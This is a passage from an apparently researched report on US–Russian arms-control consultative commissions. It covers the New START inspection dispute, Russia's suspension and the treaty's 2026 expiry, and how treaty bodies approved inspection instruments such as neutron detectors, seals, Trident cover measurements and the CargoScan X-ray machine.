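Still, the dispute mattered for the treaty's limits. The United States declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers in March 2023, the most the treaty allowed, according to a survey for the American Society of International Law, *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). Russia also objected to four silos that the United States called "training silos" and did not count. If all 101 items had counted, the United States would have been about an eighth over the limit.

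According to *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023), the United States replied that it had exhibited the converted launchers and bombers and that Russia could examine them as the treaty allowed. The treaty also did not explicitly require conversions to be irreversible. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, judged that the United States had chosen its method in good faith, but thought it would probably have objected if it had been in Russia's place.

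The wording gave Russia a right to confirm the result but did not say what would happen if Russia was unconvinced by the evidence. The SCC had handled a similar problem better in 1974, with its rule that restoring a dismantled component must not take substantially less time than building a new one. A comparable test for Trident tubes, such as a minimum number of weeks in a shipyard to restore them, would have given the delegations something to measure.

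The commission kept meeting despite this dispute. It held its fourteenth session in October 2017 and five more by October 2021. Inspections continued until 2020. Early in 2021 Russia agreed to extend the treaty for five years, although the United States had not changed the conversions.

But none of those five sessions produced a published agreement. The sessions were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell why. The delegations may have run out of procedures that needed revising, or the dispute may have made Russia less willing to sign anything.

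### Why inspections did not resume

In March 2020 the two governments agreed to pause inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the commission stopped meeting too. In TASS's *Russian-US commission on New START Treaty to meet in Geneva*, Ryabkov announced that it would meet again on 5 October 2021. The session ended on 14 October, as Bugos reported, and the commission never held another.

For a while it seemed that inspections would resume. The US Defense Department said in October 2021 that they would restart on 1 November, but in mid-November the State Department suggested that they had not, according to the Arms Control Association. In December Ryabkov said that the visits would resume when the health situation improved. After Russia invaded Ukraine ten weeks later, the Biden administration paused its wider strategic stability talks with Moscow, though the two sides kept discussing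 how to restart inspections.

Washington also pressed for the return of inspectors by making it the first step towards talks on a treaty to follow New START, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections* explains.

In June 2022 the United States decided not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it notified Russia that it intended to inspect a site. Russia announced the same day that it was temporarily exempting all its sites from inspection. Ryabkov said the American notice had "worked as the trigger" and looked like a provocation, according to JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022).

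The Russian Foreign Ministry set out Moscow's case in its *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022). It cited a protocol clause that let a party exempt sites from inspection in exceptional cases, for purposes "not inconsistent with the Treaty". Its reasons were mostly practical. Normal flights between the two countries had stopped, American allies had closed their airspace to planes carrying Russian inspectors, and countries on the possible routes had tightened their visa rules. American inspectors faced none of these obstacles on their way to Russia.

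The ministry added that the United States was recording more than 120,000 new COVID-19 cases a day, which put its inspectors and aircrew at risk. It promised to lift the exemption as soon as the two sides had solved these problems.

Washington denied that there was a travel problem. It said Russian inspectors had the visas they needed and could travel on their own planes by usable routes or on commercial flights. The State Department later argued that the exemption clause was meant for specific conditions at specific facilities, and that Russia had not named any. The American reading of the clause is more convincing, because an indefinite exemption for every site eliminates the right to inspect. But Russia may have been right that its inspectors had trouble travelling, at least in the first months after the airspace closures.

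This question suited a consultative commission. The JCIC had twice rewritten the rules on inspectors' flight routes, and the BCC's delegations could have done the same. They could also have reviewed the routes and visas together to find out which government was right. In the autumn of 2022, both governments agreed to hold a session.

### The cancelled session in Cairo

The two sides chose Cairo, apparently because Russia no longer considered Switzerland neutral after the Swiss joined the sanctions over Ukraine (Bloomberg, 2022). The session was scheduled for 29 November to 6 December, and Ryabkov had named the return of inspections as one of its main topics, according to TASS.

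On 28 November Russia called off the talks. Lee (2022), in *U.S. says Russia abruptly postponed resumption of arms control talks*, reported that the United States complained of receiving no explanation, though Russia had promised to propose new dates.

According to *Russia Delays Meeting on New START* (Bugos, 2022), Ryabkov the next day cited technical concerns, including an alleged American failure to carry out the treaty fully, and political ones, including the war. He insisted that Russia was postponing the session, not cancelling it. He also said that the decision had come from "the political level", so the Russian commissioner could hardly have reversed it. But the Arms Control Association recorded that he later said, "It's just been canceled". In early December, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that the two countries could not discuss strategic stability while ignoring events in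 Ukraine.

The protocol required a session within 45 days of the date one side had requested. Counting from 29 November, the deadline was 13 January 2023, but Russia offered no date. Later that month Ryabkov described arms control between the two countries as "deadlocked".

On 31 January the State Department told Congress that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections and failing to reschedule the session. It did not accuse Russia of exceeding the warhead limit, though Russia's latest declaration, of 1,549 warheads, was one below it. A senior official said that both violations were "easily remedied". The allies called on Russia to return to the commission.

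Russia was still sending routine data about its missiles while it refused to receive inspectors or discuss their return. By March 2022 the two sides had exchanged more than 23,100 notifications, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. By 1 February 2023 the total was 25,449. Over the same period, the number of inspections stayed at 328 and the number of BCC sessions at 19.

### Technical complaints and political conditions

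NATO members had also declared that the United States was complying with the treaty. The Russian Foreign Ministry disputed this on 8 February in its *Foreign Ministry statement regarding the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2023), which combined very different kinds of complaints.

Some of the ministry's complaints were technical. It repeated that the United States had wrongly excluded more than 100 launchers and bombers from the count, and that travel restrictions kept Russian inspectors away. The delegations could have worked on a stricter conversion procedure and an agreed flight route, which might have resolved these complaints.

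The ministry also had complaints about American policy that no technical change, such as a new inspection procedure, could have resolved. It objected to the growth of American missile defences, the supply of weapons to Ukraine and what it called Washington's goal of inflicting a "strategic defeat" on Russia. It called American requests for inspections "openly cynical" because, it alleged, Ukraine had tried to strike the same strategic bases with American help.

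The ministry also listed sessions of the BCC among the "positive signals or concessions" that would be inappropriate until Washington changed its policy. Moscow was treating meetings as a favour to Washington, although the treaty required them regularly. By refusing to meet, Russia also gave up the main forum for pressing its own complaint about the converted launchers.

Once Russia refused to meet in the BCC, the delegations could not settle even the questions on which they might have agreed. In this respect the deadlock was worse than the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar. During that dispute, Soviet delegates kept attending the SCC while denying the radar's purpose, and the two sides still signed a technical understanding there in 1985.

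Bugos reported that Heather Williams, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, thought Russia had probably tried to use New START as leverage against American support for Ukraine. The timing supports this view, because Russia had lived with the conversion dispute for years and extended the treaty despite it, and the travel restrictions resulted from the war. But the war does not explain everything, because the two sides had already failed to restart inspections in the autumn of 2021.

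### Suspension and expiry

On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START but not withdrawing. He signed the decision into law a week later. The treaty had no provision for suspension, according to the Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension*.

Russia's Foreign Ministry gave two legal grounds for the suspension: a material breach by the United States and a fundamental change in circumstances since the signing. The State Department called the suspension legally invalid, so in its view Russia committed a new violation whenever it failed to send required data. Russia promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits until it expired and to keep giving notice of missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

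In March 2023 the United States proposed an emergency session of the BCC, and Russia promptly refused. The United States then reduced its own cooperation in stages. It withheld its half-yearly data that month, though it voluntarily published its overall totals in May. From 1 June it also stopped sending most routine notifications and, as Reuters reported, telemetry from American launches. The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) presents these steps as lawful countermeasures. Officials said the steps were reversible and meant to bring Russia back into compliance, but Russia did not resume compliance.

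By 2024 little remained of the verification system except each side's own satellites and other sensors. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for that year, the US State Department recorded no inspections in Russia, no BCC sessions, no Russian data and no exchange of telemetry. The department also said Russia had failed to hold the yearly discussion, citing the sentence that Agreement 6 had added to the protocol.

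US officials had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. But they thought it was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. The half-yearly declarations would have given them a baseline that inspectors could have checked. In December 2024 Russia repeated its promise to keep to the limits but declined to discuss the American concern.

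In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the central limits for another year after the treaty expired. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* reports that the White House press secretary said the proposal sounded "pretty good". President Trump eventually turned it down. The offer concerned the limits, so accepting it would not by itself have brought back inspections or the commission.

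New START expired on 5 February 2026. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) still listed problems with carrying out "certain aspects of the Treaty" among Moscow's reasons for the suspension three years earlier.

As of December 2026, the two governments have not set up a successor to the BCC. In August, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue between the two countries and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

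The American, Russian and Chinese presidents discussed nuclear weapons at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, called this useful but "woefully insufficient" in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The three countries already had a formal dialogue on nuclear matters with Britain and France, which had produced no tangible results on arms control since 2010. The day after the summit, Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks with the United States, with or without China, according to RT's *Рябков* (2026).

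## How were new and altered measuring instruments approved?

While the BCC was still meeting, its delegations approved several changes to inspectors' instruments. These are the closest precedents in the treaties for updating an AI verifier, because each involved a device that one side owned and the other had reason to distrust.

The host worried that an instrument might reveal more to inspectors than the treaty allowed, such as how a warhead was built. The inspectors worried that the host might deceive them by tampering with the instrument or by arranging what it would measure. Most of the rules on instruments address one of these fears, and a few address both.

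### Three routes for a replacement

New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* listed everything an inspection team could bring, down to ten flashlights and two rolls of adhesive tape. Inspectors could replace an item if the host agreed, and the procedure for getting that agreement depended on how much the new item differed from the old one.

- If the two were identical, the inspectors sent a list of the replacements along with their notice of the inspection, naming the maker and model if they knew them.
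- If the new item had a corresponding purpose and characteristics, the two governments had to agree on it through diplomatic channels before it arrived.
- If its purpose or characteristics were different, the two sides had to agree on it in the BCC.

The commission thus had to deal only with instruments that were really new. The annex did not say who decided whether the characteristics of two devices corresponded, but in practice the host had the advantage. It could impound any item it thought could do something unconnected with the inspection. The item then stayed in storage at the airport until the team took it home. The two sides could argue about it later in the BCC, but the inspectors lost the use of it at once.

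Inspectors needed satellite navigation receivers to confirm a silo's location and cameras to record anything ambiguous. The annex required the host to supply both, because a foreign team could also use them for spying. The host chose the navigation system, and one of its escorts took each photograph from an angle the two sides had agreed on.

This protected the host's secrets but made it easier for the host to cheat. To make cheating harder, the annex required a commercially available camera with a resolution of at least 10 megapixels and let inspectors check that each print was in focus. The two sides also exchanged coordinates for each airport where inspectors arrived, apparently so that a team could test a receiver at a known position.

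### Detectors that could measure only neutrons

Plutonium emits neutrons, so a neutron detector can help inspectors confirm that an object is not a nuclear warhead. An instrument that also measured gamma rays could reveal much more about the material inside a warhead.

The original annex described the American equipment precisely. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of American nuclear weapons, had custom-built the two neutron detectors around helium-3, a gas that reacts with neutrons. The two electronic counters were modified Eberline ESP-2s. In April 2017 the Bilateral Consultative Commission deleted these names in Agreement 7. The new text required only two neutron detectors with preamplifiers and cables, able to count for between 5 and 150 seconds, and two electronic counters with a manual.

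The annex had described Russia's detectors in the same general words from the start, but it had also set minimum requirements for them, such as a battery life of 16 hours, a weight of no more than five kilograms and less than one false count every ten minutes. It also specified two software modes, one that compared the neutron count with the natural background and one that counted neutrons for a period the operator chose. The 2017 agreement added no such requirements for the American equipment.

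After the change, the United States could probably bring any manufacturer's detector that fit the description. Russia therefore knew less in advance about what would arrive. The rest of Agreement 7 appears to compensate for this, since it controls what could happen to a detector once it was in the country. The same rules applied to Russian detectors in the United States.

The most important rule required the parties to declare a detector "inoperable" if they found that it could measure any radiation other than neutrons. The detector then had to leave the country. The rule applied whether they discovered the problem during the host's examination, during a check that the detector worked, or while inspectors were using it. Calling a working detector "inoperable" let the host get rid of it without accusing the inspectors of spying. Agreement 7 did not specify who would decide if the two sides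 disagreed about what a detector could do.

Each side could also put its own seals on the carrying cases while the detectors were in the country, so that nobody could open a case alone without leaving a trace. When the inspectors needed a detector, representatives of both sides had to be present as the seals came off. If a seal was damaged or lost on the way to a site, the leaders of the inspectors and the escorts decided on the spot, based on the circumstances, whether the team could still use the detector. Either side could ask for another check that the detector worked, at a place the host chose.

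Maintenance was another chance to alter a detector. If the equipment stayed in the host country, only the inspecting side could service it, and had to do so at the airport, according to the manual, while the host watched. Inspectors could also change or charge batteries at the inspection site, before checking that the detector worked. For any repair, the detector had to leave the country, probably because a repair means opening the device and replacing parts, and an observer can't easily tell whether a new part does more than the old one.

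When the detector came back, the host could examine it again. The repair rule delayed the inspectors somewhat, but the host did not have to judge a repair as it happened. Equipment outside the agreed set had to stay at the airport, so inspectors could not connect a separate device to the detector at the site.

### Checking whether the host had opened the box

The seals in Agreement 7 built on an earlier arrangement. With the host's consent, inspectors could leave equipment in storage at the airport between visits, and the detectors had tamper-proof containers. But a container stored there was out of its owner's sight for months. In September 2012 the commissioners signed Agreement 4, which let inspectors bring equipment to seal these containers and check later whether anyone had disturbed them.

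The sealing equipment was also a new device, so the host needed protection from it. The Bilateral Consultative Commission required commercially available makes and models that both governments could buy. Russia, for instance, could buy the model the Americans proposed and take it apart to look for hidden functions, which would have been harder with a custom-built American device.

The approval process had fixed steps.

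1. Before bringing a model for the first time, the inspecting side sent a formal notification naming the manufacturer and the model.
2. The host had 30 days to answer. It could consent or refuse, but a refusal had to include reasons.
3. If the inspecting side later wanted a different make or model, it had to meet the same requirements again.

A host had to give reasons for a refusal, so the other side had something to respond to, perhaps by proposing another model. The host could still give poor reasons. Agreement 4 did not treat silence as consent, whereas under the annex, a host automatically accepted a type of inspection aircraft on the first list if it did not object within ten days. The delegations apparently thought that a device used on the detectors' containers needed an explicit answer.

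They also restricted how inspectors could use the sealing equipment. It had to stay at the airport, inspectors could use it only with an escort present, and the team that brought it had to take it home. Inspectors could not use it on the container for the calibration source, a small neutron emitter that was part of the detector set.

If the equipment indicated tampering, the team leader had to give the escort the data before leaving the country and attach a copy to the inspection report. The host could then see the evidence while the container was still there to examine. The two sides would take any dispute to the BCC or settle it by other agreed means.

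### What was under the Trident's cover?

Covers on warheads caused a longer dispute. Under START, the host could prepare the front section of a missile before inspectors looked at it, according to the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 3 to the Inspection Protocol*. Covers hid the design of the reentry vehicles but could also hide an extra vehicle.

START counted each American Trident II missile as carrying eight warheads. Russia complained that the United States would not allow inspections thorough enough to confirm the actual number. The Arms Control Association's *START I Cuts on Track; U.S. Violations Charged*, an article apparently from 1998, cites Russian press reports of this complaint and says it was under discussion in the JCIC. An American official would not comment on the details but said the United States believed it was complying.

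The United States eventually responded with a demonstration at the Kings Bay submarine base in Georgia on 7–9 February 2005, which later inspections could use as a reference. The Americans showed how the cover was installed and used a device to measure the distance from the top of the cover to the top of the missile's third-stage motor. The benchmark was 23 centimetres for one type of cover and 24 for the other. If later inspectors found nearly the same distance, the cover was sitting as it had in the demonstration, and there was presumably no room under it for a ninth reentry vehicle.

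By 7 November 2005 the two sides disagreed only about how many measurements to take, according to a leaked American cable, US Mission Geneva's *Working Group Meeting on Trident RVOSI and Tridents in Containers* (2005). The Russians offered two options. In the first, each of two groups of inspectors would watch two measurements, and the delegations would average all the results. The Americans had rejected essentially the same idea the week before. In the second, each group would watch one measurement, and the average would be accepted if the two results differed by no more than three centimetres. The heads of delegation discussed the proposals that afternoon.

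The United States announced the result two days later, in US Mission Geneva's *Unclassified Attachment to the U.S. Closing Plenary Statement* (2005). Each of two pairs of inspectors would watch one measurement. Both readings had to be within three centimetres of the benchmark, and their average would go into the inspection report. The two sides took at least seven years to get from the complaint to this procedure, although their last disagreement was only about whether to measure twice or four times.

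According to the U.S. government's *Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of Trident II SLBMs* (2005), inspectors put an asterisk in the column where they would normally have confirmed a number. A note then explained that the measurement had "indirectly confirmed" that the missile carried no more than eight reentry vehicles. This wording let Russia accept the procedure without its inspectors having to claim that they had counted the warheads.

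This procedure expired with START in 2009. In February 2014 the BCC delegations revived it in Agreement 5, reusing a nine-year-old demonstration from START. The agreement cites the demonstration at Kings Bay "on February 7-9, 2005", five years before New START was signed. The date does not appear to be a misprint, because the American statement of November 2005 gives the same dates, place and benchmarks.

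They made some changes to the procedure, which the Bilateral Consultative Commission set out in four steps.

1. Before viewing the missile, the whole inspection team could examine the measuring device to confirm that it was equivalent to the one used in 2005.
2. After the last subgroup of inspectors had viewed the covered front section, the Americans installed the device while those inspectors watched.
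3. The Americans took two measurements, and the inspectors read the results and calculated the average.
4. The average could differ from the benchmark by no more than three centimetres. It therefore had to be between 20 and 26 centimetres for a Type A cover, and between 21 and 27 for a Type B.

The new test was slightly looser. In 2005 each reading had to be within three centimetres of the benchmark, but in 2014 only the average did. Readings of 19 and 25 centimetres on a Type A cover would have failed the first test and passed the second, since their average is 22. The difference probably mattered little, because a reentry vehicle is far larger than a few centimetres. The new rule was firmer in another respect, because under START the United States had only stated its intention to use the device, and now it was required to.

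The measurement showed only that the cover was in the same position as before. It could not distinguish the two types of cover, because their benchmarks differed by one centimetre and the tolerance was three centimetres, and it could not show that the original demonstration had been honest. The device did not have to be the original one, but the inspectors had to satisfy themselves that it was equivalent. This allowed the delegations to permit a replacement without another demonstration.

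### The same problem on the Russian side

The Americans had a similar difficulty with the SS-25, a truck-mounted Russian missile that START counted as carrying one warhead. According to the Washington Times (2010), American compliance reports had accused Moscow of blocking warhead inspections on its mobile missiles. Russia offered to demonstrate the SS-25's cover. In talks on 3 November 2005, the American delegation stressed that the demonstration had to be relevant to future inspections, according to a cable from US Mission Geneva (2005). The Russians said that inspectors would be able to repeat the measurements later.

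The demonstration took place in February 2006 at a Russian missile base. Both sides signed a report recording four dimensions of the cover, including its assembled length of 229 centimetres. According to the U.S. government's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007), inspectors would check that a cover matched the one demonstrated by measuring each dimension twice. The average had to be within five percent of the reported figure.

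Russia assembled this cover from several parts, so inspectors also needed to know that nobody had changed it after they measured it. The escorts threaded a wire cable through every component of the rear frame, and the inspectors sealed its ends. The escorts then tied a cord around one of the frame's spokes, leaving its ends sticking out from under the installed cover. The inspectors put two seals on these ends and could see them throughout the 15 minutes allowed for viewing the missile. After the cover came off, they checked the cable, the cord and all three seals. These checks let them be fairly confident that the cover had not changed, even though they had seen almost nothing of the warhead.

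The parties also arranged to try the new procedure before committing themselves to it. Russia would be ready to use it 45 days after all the parties had exchanged statements about the procedure. The statements would enter into force only 30 days after the first inspection that followed the exchange, provided the United States raised no serious question in the meantime. Such a question had to appear in the inspectors' report, concern their inability to confirm the number of reentry vehicles, and be one the two sides had failed to resolve at the site. The United States could therefore reject a procedure that failed in practice, but it could not invent an objection later for unrelated reasons.

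The parties had already planned a similar trial, described in the *Statement of Policy by the United States of America* (2006), for checking Trident missiles stored in containers. Inspectors would identify the type of missile with a visual reference aid based on demonstrations from June 2000. They could choose two containers, and the Americans would open all the hatches on them that had been open in the demonstrations. If the inspectors still could not tell which type of missile was inside, they kept the right to have it taken out.

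Podvig and Woolf argue that technical solutions can open "political space" for resolving more serious disputes, and that this works best when both sides want to avoid a political dispute. The agreements on covers seem to fit, because each side wanted to see more of the other's missiles while showing less of its own, and so had reason to accept an indirect method.

### Playing back the other side's tapes

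Telemetry created a different kind of dependence. The country that launched a missile recorded the data and, as the treaty required, gave the tapes to the other country, which could not read them without the right playback machine.

In November 1991, the American and Soviet representatives to the JCIC agreed in letters, published in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty JCIC Correspondence*, that each side would demonstrate its tapes and playback equipment to up to 17 observers from the other. The tapes had to contain telemetry from an actual flight test or a full representation of it. The demonstration had to enable the observers to "fully understand" the technical requirements for playing the tapes, and the observers could take the tapes home.

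A year later the JCIC agreed on how the machines would be delivered. Agreement 6 of November 1992, in the US State Department collection, listed the equipment that the United States and Russia would give each other, by make and model number. The American list included a Metrum tape recorder and, as a gesture of goodwill, a telemetry receiver and related equipment. Each country would install its machines at its own expense, at a place the other had chosen. Before the installers left, both sides had to confirm in a written report that the equipment worked as its technical documentation specified.

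The country that received a machine could not pass it on to other states or let anyone use it without an official need. This protected the maker from a wider leak. Some of the American equipment was an updated version of what the Russians had seen in the demonstration, and in a footnote, the parties declared it "fully capable of serving as a substitute". The footnote was part of the agreement, so the parties approved the newer models when they approved the text and did not need a separate demonstration of each.

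Russia later demonstrated more of its own equipment in Moscow from 25 to 27 January 1993. Another agreement, in the same collection as *Additional Procedures Governing the Operation of the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*, added this equipment to the list.

After New START replaced the old system, the Bilateral Consultative Commission set out in Agreement 1 of February 2012 how to demonstrate any later equipment. The side providing the data had to show the playback equipment working with every type of recording it planned to hand over, answer questions, and leave sample recordings behind. The other side had to be able to "get an idea of" the full set of equipment and the technical requirements. This sounds less demanding than the 1991 standard, though the difference may only reflect the translation.

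Agreement 3, signed seven months later, required each side to let the other buy the equipment it had demonstrated, together with software, documentation and spare parts. The Russian list had one player, made by a research centre in St Petersburg. The Americans offered one made in Maryland, along with a keyboard, a mouse and two cables.

A recipient has some reason to distrust a player built by the sender, since the player could leave out part of the data. Agreement 1 reduced this risk by requiring the sender to describe its recording formats and encoding methods well enough for the recipient to convert the data back to the form it had on board the missile. A government that doubted the player could, at least in principle, write its own software and compare the results.

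### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The most serious quarrel over an instrument arose under a fourth treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned medium-range missiles and created its own consultative body, the Special Verification Commission, with powers much like those of the JCIC. The commission first met in June 1988, according to a history by the American inspection agency on the Federation of American Scientists website. Much of its early work concerned monitoring missile factories.

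The factory at Votkinsk still made the SS-25, which the INF Treaty allowed, and the Americans wanted to be sure that no banned SS-20 left in the same kind of railcar. They planned to X-ray each missile with a large machine called CargoScan. In June 1989 the Soviets still had to approve its technical documents. The Soviets also had to approve the machine and its operating procedures after the Americans had installed and tested it, according to another part of the history posted by the Federation of American Scientists. In December the two sides signed a memorandum that authorised equipment and procedures for monitoring the factories.

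The memorandum did not settle when CargoScan was ready for use. In February 1990 the Americans considered it ready, but Soviet officials raised concerns about X-ray safety, joint operation and the storage of magnetic tapes. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, replied that the treaty and the memorandum already authorised its use. Justin Lifflander, one of the American inspectors, later wrote in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the Soviets were unsure how powerful X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and feared that the images would reveal details of its design.

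On 1 March a railcar with a missile left the factory, and the Soviets refused to let the Americans scan it. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building in the American compound while their governments talked. Lifflander recalls that the factory faced fines for late delivery, and that the Soviets asked, half-jokingly, whether the Americans would help pay the $27,000 it already owed.

On the evening of 9 March the Soviets said that the railcar would leave. Peterson protested that they were denying the Americans a treaty right, and asked them to open the missile's canister, as the treaty allowed. The Soviets opened it, and the inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages. This suggested an SS-25, since the SS-20 had only two. Two more railcars left that day after manual inspections but without a scan.

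Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and the two governments sent experts to Votkinsk. The defence secretary's representative to the Special Verification Commission led the American group. The experts spent five days reviewing the machine's procedures with the people who would use it. According to the Federation of American Scientists copy of the history, they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan work as the memorandum provided. By the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles.

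Both sides had a case. The Americans had written authorisation for the machine, but the agency's own history describes Soviet approval of the equipment and procedures as the last step before scanning could begin. The two governments had agreed to use CargoScan but had not settled who would declare it ready. Once they sent people who understood the machine, they solved the problem in less than a month. Lifflander reports that the Americans treated the incident as an "ambiguity" and not a violation, which probably helped.

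American and Soviet negotiators working on START followed the INF experience closely. The parties agreed on the technical details of the equipment for the new monitoring at Votkinsk 20 months before START entered into force, which left ample time to sort out any differences. In October 1992 the United States provided a list of the equipment, with makers and models, and a second document with the technical specifications. The parties accepted the list and adopted the specifications in Joint Statement 10 of April 1993, which is in the US State Department collection.

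### Which safeguards recur?

The same methods recur in these cases. The table shows what each one offered the side that feared revealing too much and the side that feared deception.

| Safeguard | Example | Against learning too much | Against being deceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed specifications | Votkinsk equipment, 1993 | The host knows what each device can do | – |
| Models both sides can buy | Sealing equipment, 2012 | The host can study the same model | – |
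| Notice, and reasons for refusal | Sealing equipment, 2012 | The host can refuse a model before it arrives | The inspectors can challenge a refusal |
| Limited functions | Neutron detectors, 2017 | A detector that measures anything else has to leave | – |
| Seals from both sides | Detector cases, 2017 | The inspectors cannot alter a detector unseen | The host cannot alter it either |
| Watched maintenance, repair abroad | Neutron detectors, 2017 | The host sees any servicing in its country | The host's technicians never service the detector |
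| Demonstration and benchmark | Trident II cover, 2005 and 2014 | The cover stays on | The inspectors can detect a change in its position |
| Trial before entry into force | SS-25 cover, 2007 | – | The inspectors can reject a method that fails |
| Older method as a fallback | CargoScan, 1990 | – | The inspectors can still check the missile |

Some of these safeguards reduce one risk but create another. A host that can buy the inspectors' model of seal to check it for hidden functions can also practise opening it without leaving a trace. If a benchmark is published, a cheating host knows exactly which measurement it has to reproduce. The parties partly compensated by combining methods, as with the measurements, cable and seals on the SS-25's cover.

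Seals worked well for both sides because each mainly feared that the other would open the case alone. They depend on the device staying the same while the case is closed, which is a fair assumption for a neutron detector. Seals cannot reveal a fault or hidden function that was already there when the case was sealed. To check for those, the host examined the device and the inspectors tested it against a known source.

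The agreements do not record whether a host ever refused a model of sealing equipment or sent back a detector because it measured the wrong kind of radiation. Inspectors also had little time to work under the last set of rules, since the two governments paused inspections less than three years after signing Agreement 7.

The fallback may have been the most valuable protection when the two sides could not agree. At Votkinsk, the inspectors could measure the railcars and look inside a canister while the argument over the X-ray machine continued. This was slower than a scan and more intrusive, because the Soviets had to open a canister they would have preferred to keep closed. But it let the Americans check what was leaving the factory even without the new instrument.

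## Would other decision rules have avoided the deadlocks?

In March 1990 American and Soviet experts at Votkinsk settled the dispute over the X-ray machine in five days. The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar lasted six years, and the New START commission did not meet after October 2021. In all three cases a settlement required both sides' consent, so that requirement alone cannot explain why some disputes ended quickly and others did not.

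The decision rule still matters because it determines what happens while the two sides disagree. Under a rule of consent, nothing changes until both sides agree, so a government that prefers the current situation gains by refusing. For example, the Soviet Union kept its radar, and the United States kept its converted launchers out of the count.

### The argument over the SCC

In 1985, while the radar was still under construction, Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, and Michael Krepon, an arms control analyst, defended the SCC as a neglected tool in their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *SCC*. The delegations could discuss even amendments, but neither government had chosen to negotiate or amend agreements there. On this view, the two governments could get more out of the SCC without changing its rules. Graybeal and Krepon returned to the subject in *Improving the Utility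 and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* (1988).

The 1985 article also conceded that the SCC, which could not impose sanctions, could succeed only when both countries' leaders wanted a mutually acceptable solution.

The commission's history supports this. Everard's chapter *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration* says that the commission Reagan neglected had been particularly active under Carter. Since the decision rule was the same under both presidents, the difference in activity probably came mostly from the governments. But the disputes had also become harder to resolve, because demolishing a radar is harder than removing a shelter from a missile silo.

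Ford thought that such bodies work well enough with a partner who generally acts in good faith, but that they are weak against a serious violator because they require agreement. He also thought having a commission could make matters worse. The Soviets insisted in public that the Krasnoyarsk question belonged only in the SCC, implying that anyone who took it elsewhere was giving up on arms control. Ford also wrote that someone in politics always wants to try once more for a friendly solution.

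One objection to Ford's argument is that Washington did not need Moscow's consent to act. Ford himself points out that neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush declared a material breach, and he blames a lack of political nerve. If he is right, a stronger commission would not have helped much, because officials in Washington would still have needed the nerve to use its powers.

Secrecy makes the argument hard to settle, because the SCC's defenders cannot point to most of its successes and its critics judge it largely by the disputes that became public. Everard, in *Standing Consultative Commission on Arms Limitation*, suggests that secrecy helped the commission to work relatively well.

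### A commission with nothing to decide

The 2002 Moscow Treaty gave its Bilateral Implementation Commission no power to interpret the terms or make binding changes, so the commission had no decisions to deadlock over. Ford describes it as little more than a group for diplomatic consultation.

In its *Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (as passed by the Senate)*, the U.S. Senate said it expected consultations before meetings of the treaty's commission and a description of the issues raised within 30 days afterwards. It did not ask to be consulted on whether a proposal amounted to an amendment, though it later did for New START.

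According to Ford, American officials left verification out of the treaty partly because they expected Russia to make the reductions anyway. That was a reasonable judgment about warhead numbers. But the commission had no power to arrange inspections during the fourteen months between the end of START's inspections and New START's entry into force, which for inspectors had the same result as a deadlock.

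### How Open Skies replaced film

The Open Skies Treaty is a better comparison, because its commission had to approve a new technology. The treaty, signed in 1992 and in force from 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it. By the late 2000s it had 34 members, including the United States and Russia. It limited cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres, enough to identify a tank but not to study it closely.

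The Open Skies Consultative Commission decided by consensus, which the treaty defined as the absence of any objection. In the treaty text published by the Government of Canada, Article X allows the commission to update the types and capabilities of sensors and states that these updates are not amendments. The negotiators thus settled in advance whether these changes required an amendment, a question that under New START depended on the meaning of "substantive".

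By the mid-2000s, manufacturers were giving up aerial film. A group of sensor experts from the member states resumed work in 2005 after more than seven years of inactivity, according to the *Report to the 2010 Review Conference* (2010), circulated by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The experts had a deadline because several of the commission's technical decisions were due to expire at the end of that year. They later questioned seven camera makers, gave every delegation the images from a series of test flights, and practised analysing digital images together before drafting the rules.

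Hartwig Spitzer, a Hamburg physicist who took part in the expert group as an observer, explains in *News from Open Skies* (2009) that the experts worked out the procedures and the commission then adopted them. The commission adopted the main decision on digital cameras in May 2010. The discussions had taken four years, mainly because of Russian reservations, according to *Open Skies in Turbulence* (Spitzer 2023, written in 2011). After the decision, Russia became the first country to present a digital camera for approval.

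Software was the hardest part. Orych (2015) explains in *Entering the digital era of the Open Skies Treaty* that software may be able to improve the resolution of a digital image after it is recorded, which is impossible with film. A camera that kept to the resolution limit in the air might therefore yield a sharper picture on the ground than the limit allowed.

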